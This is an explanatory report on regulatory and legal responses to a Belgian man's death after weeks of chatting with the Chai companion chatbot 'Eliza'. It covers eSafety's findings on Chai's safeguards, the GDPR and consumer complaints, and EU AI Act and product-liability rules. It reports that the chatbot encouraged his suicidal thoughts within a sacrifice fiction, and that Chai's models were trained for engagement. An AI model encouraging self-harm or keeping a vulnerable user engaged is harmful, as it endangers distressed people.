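Senators Padilla and Welch wrote to Chai asking what safety measures it had introduced, when it had introduced them, and whether any studies showed that they worked. They also asked what data had trained the models, who made decisions about safety, how many people worked on it, and how the company looked after staff who had to read disturbing material. Answers would have settled much of the uncertainty about the crisis message, but the letter was only a request, and no reply from Chai appears to be public. Futurism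 reported that the company did not respond when CNN asked about the letter.

### What the Australian regulator found

On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices requiring answers from Chai Research and three other companies that run companion apps (Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI). It published the results in March 2026 as *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The report covers July to September 2025 and focuses on children, though many of the safeguards it examines would also protect adults.

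The regulator found that Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, unlike Character.AI, did not direct users to support when they detected self-harm in users' messages. In 2023, Beauchamp had described to Vice a message that would appear under such conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the regulator's finding about Chai.

Chai told eSafety that it classifies the intent behind a message. It said that if the classifier detects an intention to self-harm, a different model takes over, makes clear that the message is not appropriate for the service, and provides "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety printed this statement in the same report as its finding that Chai offered no referral, and did not explain the discrepancy.

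Several explanations are possible. The "resources" may be text that the second model writes, which might not include a helpline, and eSafety may not have counted that as directing users to support. Chai may also have answered some questions less completely than others. The company may have dropped the 2023 message when it introduced the second model, but this isn't in the findings. It remains uncertain what a distressed user saw in 2025.

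Handing the conversation to another model would at least fix the crisis message's main weakness, because it changes the reply itself. But it depends on the classifier detecting the danger, and Chai did not check users' messages on all its models. It used tools to detect self-harm and other harmful material in messages to 33% of its models and used none on 22%. An outside partner hosted another 11%, and eSafety considered the rest out of scope because they did not produce text, images, video or audio. Chai also reported using a reward model to prevent harmful replies from the models it hosted. In 2023, its published reward models had been trained to predict engagement.

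Chai declined to use sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text is positive or negative and can detect when a conversation is growing darker. The company called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". The objection has some merit, since a person who is well can write a tragic story full of negative sentiment. But Pierre's conversations were also a kind of shared fiction, with a sacrifice and a promised paradise, and this fiction was dangerous because he believed it.

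Chai had 6.5 trust and safety staff, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on that work, while Character.AI had 37. Of the reports that users worldwide sent over the three months, Chai confirmed 28 about self-harm and 504 about pornography as breaches of its rules. The low number for self-harm is not very reassuring, because someone who is attached to a character and wants to join it has little reason to report what it writes, and nothing suggests that Pierre ever did.

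eSafety ran no technical tests and relied on what the companies told it. That makes the findings stronger evidence of missing safeguards than of working ones, because a company has little reason to tell a regulator that it lacks a protection it has. Chai also told the regulator that it tested its models for dangerous behaviour before release and regularly afterwards. It was introducing a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm, and it later improved the way users could report problems.

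### The app in late 2026

Chai is much larger than it was when Pierre used it. In March 2023 the founders claimed five million users in total. Chai Research's funding announcement, *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT*, puts the 2025 figure at more than ten million, with two million using the app every day. On these figures, Chai had about one safety employee for every 300,000 daily users. The average session had grown from 60 to 90 minutes since January 2024, which the company presented as progress. In an April 2026 press release, the company, now called CHAI AI, reported annualised revenue of more than $80 million and "millions" of daily users (CHAI AI, 2026).

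In January 2026 Chai began requiring a paid subscription in some countries while keeping free, ad-supported access in others. It told eSafety that as of 8 March it no longer offered free access in Australia. People there can still download the app but must pay to chat. The regulator lists this among the improvements that followed its notice, and a paywall probably keeps some children out. But Beauchamp attributed the country restrictions to the rising cost of computing, so safety may not have been the reason.

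Chai's age checks were weak when eSafety examined them. The company relied on app store ratings or on users' own statements about their age, and took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age. By 12 January 2027, Apple will require an 18+ rating for companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interactions, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). Chai should fall under the rule if it still offers characters like the "possessive girlfriend" that Vice found there in 2023.

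None of these age limits would have affected Pierre. An adult in his position today would depend mainly on the classifier and the model that takes over when it detects self-harm. Tests with simulated users in crisis, like those Liao and colleagues ran, would be a good way to check that system. Their tests did not include Chai, and no comparable test of the app appears to have been published.

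## What did Belgian officials and complainants do?

Mathieu Michel, then Belgium's State Secretary for Digitalisation and responsible for privacy, spoke with Pierre's family in the week before La Libre published its article, according to The Brussels Times. On the day of publication he called the death "a grave precedent that must be taken very seriously", in Belga News Agency's translation. He wanted to establish who was responsible for such an event, and said that using a technology could not excuse "content publishers" from their responsibilities. Responsibility is hard to establish because Chai's model, rather than a person, generated Eliza's replies, using settings that either the company or one of its users had filled in.

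### The draft AI Act

Michel set up a working group to analyse the draft AI Act, which the EU had been negotiating for two years, and to propose "essential adaptations". La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023) reports that he was particularly concerned with the risk level of certain applications. The draft had four risk levels. It banned systems with unacceptable risk, set strict requirements for high-risk ones, mainly required transparency from limited-risk ones and left the rest largely unregulated.

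De Ketelaere told Lovens that the Commission was treating chatbots like Eliza as an acceptable risk, but that they belonged in the "unacceptable" or "high risk" category. An "unacceptable" classification would take the apps off the market, while "high risk" would allow them after testing and documentation. She compared them with medicines, which companies must test for side effects before selling, and this comparison fits the "high risk" category better. She also wanted awareness campaigns for doctors, psychiatrists, psychologists and the public. That spring she and Dewitte joined other academics in an open letter calling for urgent action on manipulative AI.

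On 7 June 2023 Michel brought up the death in a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Compte rendu intégral* (2023). He was answering a question about ChatGPT and privacy from Erik Gilissen, a member of the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang. Two other members had submitted questions about AI safeguards and a pause in AI development but did not ask them. Michel said that the family's story had moved him deeply and that he understood the experts who wanted a six-month pause on the riskiest AI. He also said that he had proposed a European agency for algorithms to his fellow ministers the week before, which would check how the applications citizens use work and keep the public informed.

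Michel argued that negotiators should reopen the debate on risk levels because the member states had settled their position on the AI Act before ChatGPT came out. This reasoning fits Pierre's case slightly awkwardly, since Rialan said Chai already had about 100,000 daily users in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

He mentioned a forthcoming awareness campaign and a task force on AI threats that had grown out of a national AI plan, but not the working group he had announced in March. No report or proposed amendment from that group appears to be public. Michel promised to make the risk levels a priority in early 2024, when Belgium would chair the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. But negotiators had already reached a political agreement on the law in December 2023, so it was late for major changes. Companion chatbots did not become a high-risk category.

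### The complaint to the Data Protection Authority

On 15 April 2023, Dewitte and De Ketelaere asked the Data Protection Authority to investigate Chai under an existing law, the GDPR. Dewitte explains in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* that they could have chosen another company, but picked Chai because it left part of the safety work to independent persona makers, whom it rewarded for engagement.

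Chai had no office in the EU, so Dewitte and De Ketelaere first had to show that the GDPR covered it. The law covers a foreign company if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there. They argued that Chai did both in Belgium. They added that the lack of an EU office made the procedure simpler. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cases that affect several member states. Chai had no such office, so the Belgian authority could act by itself, though only for Belgium.

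A company also needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the user's consent, a contract that requires the data, or a legitimate interest that the user's rights don't outweigh. Chai's privacy policy listed several of these without making clear which one covered which use. The policy also didn't explain how Chai had weighed its interests against its users'. The iPhone app showed a consent window, but the complainants considered it far too weak to establish free and informed consent, and they found no equivalent on Android.

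The complainants counted 68 uses of words such as "may" in the policy. It gave no definite period for deleting data and did not disclose transfers to the United States. More seriously, it did not mention that Chai processed the conversations themselves. Someone who talked to Eliza as Pierre did would have disclosed his religious beliefs and state of mind, which are among the data the GDPR protects most strictly. Beauchamp did not really dispute the general criticism. Dewitte quotes him as writing on Reddit that privacy was something the company had "not thought about".

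On 5 April 2023 the complainants had also examined the data the app sent from an iPhone. Advertising companies received details such as the phone's exact location, its battery level and a unique advertising identifier, and Chai had not obtained valid consent for this. The complainants acknowledged that this was a single test on one phone, but a regulator could easily repeat it.

Both app stores restricted Chai to people aged 17 and over, but the app did not check anyone's age. Users could turn on sexual content by confirming that they were adults, and in one test a chatbot did not change its behaviour when the user claimed to be 13. The company had reason to expect children, since Rialan had told a Cambridge newspaper in October 2022 that its audience was "mostly teenagers".

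The argument about risk relates most directly to Pierre's death. The GDPR requires companies to identify and reduce the dangers created by their use of data, including physical harm as well as loss of privacy. For high-risk uses, they must do this in a written data protection impact assessment. Dewitte and De Ketelaere found no sign that Chai had made one, and they thought psychologists and users should have taken part. They dismissed the crisis message as a one-off patch made after the press coverage. However, they inferred that there was no assessment largely from the privacy policy. Companies don't have to publish assessments, so the authority would have to ask Chai for any it had made.

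Their case against EleutherAI, which was not a target of the complaint, is weaker. They suggested it might share responsibility for the chats because it could use them to improve GPT-J. But anyone can download and run an open-source model without sending data back to its maker, and they offered no evidence that EleutherAI received any conversations. Their separate objection, that EleutherAI had no legal basis for training GPT-J on personal data from the internet, doesn't depend on whether it received the chats.

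The complainants asked the authority to restrict Chai's use of data, at least temporarily, to make the company comply with the law, and to fine it. They also wanted the authority to seek a common European position, so that an app banned in one country would not remain available in another. The authority could do all of this without ruling on why Pierre died. The complaint states only in passing that Eliza encouraged his suicide. Chai could have broken the GDPR even if Pierre had never opened the app, and a decision against the company would not show that Eliza caused his death.

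### The complaint to the economy ministry

A second complaint was emailed to Belgium's federal economy ministry on 3 June 2023. Safe AI Companion Collective, a group that campaigns for safer companion chatbots, states on its website that its members filed both complaints. This time it was easy to establish that Belgian law applied, because Chai's terms of service placed EU users under the law and courts of the country where they lived.

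The Safe AI Companion Collective's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) relies mainly on the Belgian rule that companies may sell only products and services that are reasonably safe, including under foreseeable use. The group argued that emotional dependence was foreseeable in an app that offered "friends" at any hour. Minors and emotionally unstable people were especially at risk. The group found no adequate warning in the app stores, on the website or in the terms that chatbots might send false, sexual or violent messages. It called this a safety failing and also a misleading trade practice, because buyers did not learn about one of the product's main characteristics.

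No official safety standard for AI chatbots existed, so the group judged the chatbot against two European Commission documents, the 2004 guidelines on assessing dangerous products and the 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. The ethics guidelines were the weaker part of the argument because they were voluntary. The duty to sell safe products is binding, but the ministry would have had to decide, with little precedent, what it meant for a chatbot.

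This complaint says the chatbot "contributed to a suicide" by encouraging suicidal thoughts and actions, a stronger claim about the death than the other complaint makes. It cites press reports for this and adds no new evidence. It asks the ministry only to investigate and consider measures against the risks, not to determine the cause of Pierre's death or award anything to his family.

### The Belgian investigation

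In December 2024, The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* reported that Belgian authorities had begun investigating Chai in July 2024 in response to Dewitte's complaint. The article did not name the authority or the legal grounds. Chai did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

The Data Protection Authority is the most likely candidate. Dewitte signed the complaint to it, and the newspaper described him as a privacy advocate. The published consumer complaint has no individual's name on it. If so, the grounds were probably the GDPR breaches he had alleged, though the authority could have added or dropped some.

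The fifteen months between the complaint and the investigation could partly reflect the authority's procedure. The Brussels Times' *Investigation opened into possible privacy violations by DeepSeek* describes how the authority handled a complaint about the Chinese AI company. It found the complaint admissible and sent it to its Disputes Committee, which then assigned it to the Inspection Service. The inspectors may have taken over the Chai case in July 2024.

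Neither the authority nor the ministry appears to have published a decision about Chai by December 2026, and it is unclear whether the investigation is still open. Italy's data protection regulator, however, has fined the company behind another chatbot, Replika. The European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"* lists breaches of the GDPR's rules on informing users, on a company's responsibility for its data use and on building in data protection from the start, all of which Dewitte and De Ketelaere had invoked against Chai.

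### What would the law require now?

None of the newer European rules below applied when Pierre died. The table shows what each would require if the same thing happened to another user.

| Rule | Applies from | What a regulator or claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques distorted a person's decisions and caused, or were reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
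| AI Act ban on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 | The system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of harm |
| AI Act duty to disclose AI | 2 August 2026 | The app did not tell users that they were talking to AI, and this was not obvious |
| New product liability rules | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | A defect, damage, and a causal link between them |

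The disclosure duty would have made no difference to Pierre, who told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot.

Under the manipulation ban, a regulator would not have to prove that Chai intended harm, and harm that built up over weeks could count. The regulator could use Chai's published research on engagement as evidence of what the company trained its chatbots to do. But showing that the techniques kept the man in conversation would not be enough. The regulator would need to show that they led him to a decision he would not otherwise have made. Because the ban covers harm that is "reasonably likely", tests with many simulated users could help show a risk of serious harm even if the cause of one death remained uncertain.

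The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't require proof of a manipulative technique, but it covers only certain vulnerabilities, clearly including those of children. A lasting mental illness could count as a disability, but loneliness or fear about the climate alone probably would not. No diagnosis of Pierre is public, so it's impossible to tell whether the ban would have protected him. There was also some doubt about who would enforce these rules in Belgium. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, says it was still unclear whether the Data Protection Authority would have powers under the AI Act.

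The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, education and policing, but not companion chatbots. An app sold as a medical device for treating depression could still qualify as high-risk by another route, but Chai offers friendship and entertainment. The postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would therefore change little for Chai. It would delay the rules for listed high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest, without changing the dates of the two bans or the disclosure duty.

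In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the makers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, to assess risks to health before release. Dewitte objected that this would miss companies that adapt such a model into a companion. The final law is narrower still. It requires an assessment of "systemic" risks only for the most powerful models, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by its training tokens and by six. For GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and 402 billion tokens, that gives:

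6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4.02 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²²

This is about 1/700 of the AI Act's threshold, but a model that small can evidently still hold someone's attention for six weeks.

Breaking either ban can lead to a large fine, but the family would not receive that money and would have to sue for compensation. The new Product Liability Directive makes suing easier. It explicitly treats software as a product, which the 1985 rules had left uncertain, and it covers death and medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user who survived would need to show more than distress. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and products already on the market by then remain under the old rules.

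Claimants have to prove that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect, but not that the company was careless. An app that kept talking to a suicidal user without mentioning help may well be defective by that standard. Chai later added a crisis message, but under the directive a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

The causal link would be the hardest part to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and if the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. In a case like Pierre's, that evidence could include the persona's settings and the scores of the replies the system rejected. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the causal link if the claimant shows it is likely. The company can challenge this presumption,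 probably by pointing to the user's earlier crisis and his condition before he found the app.
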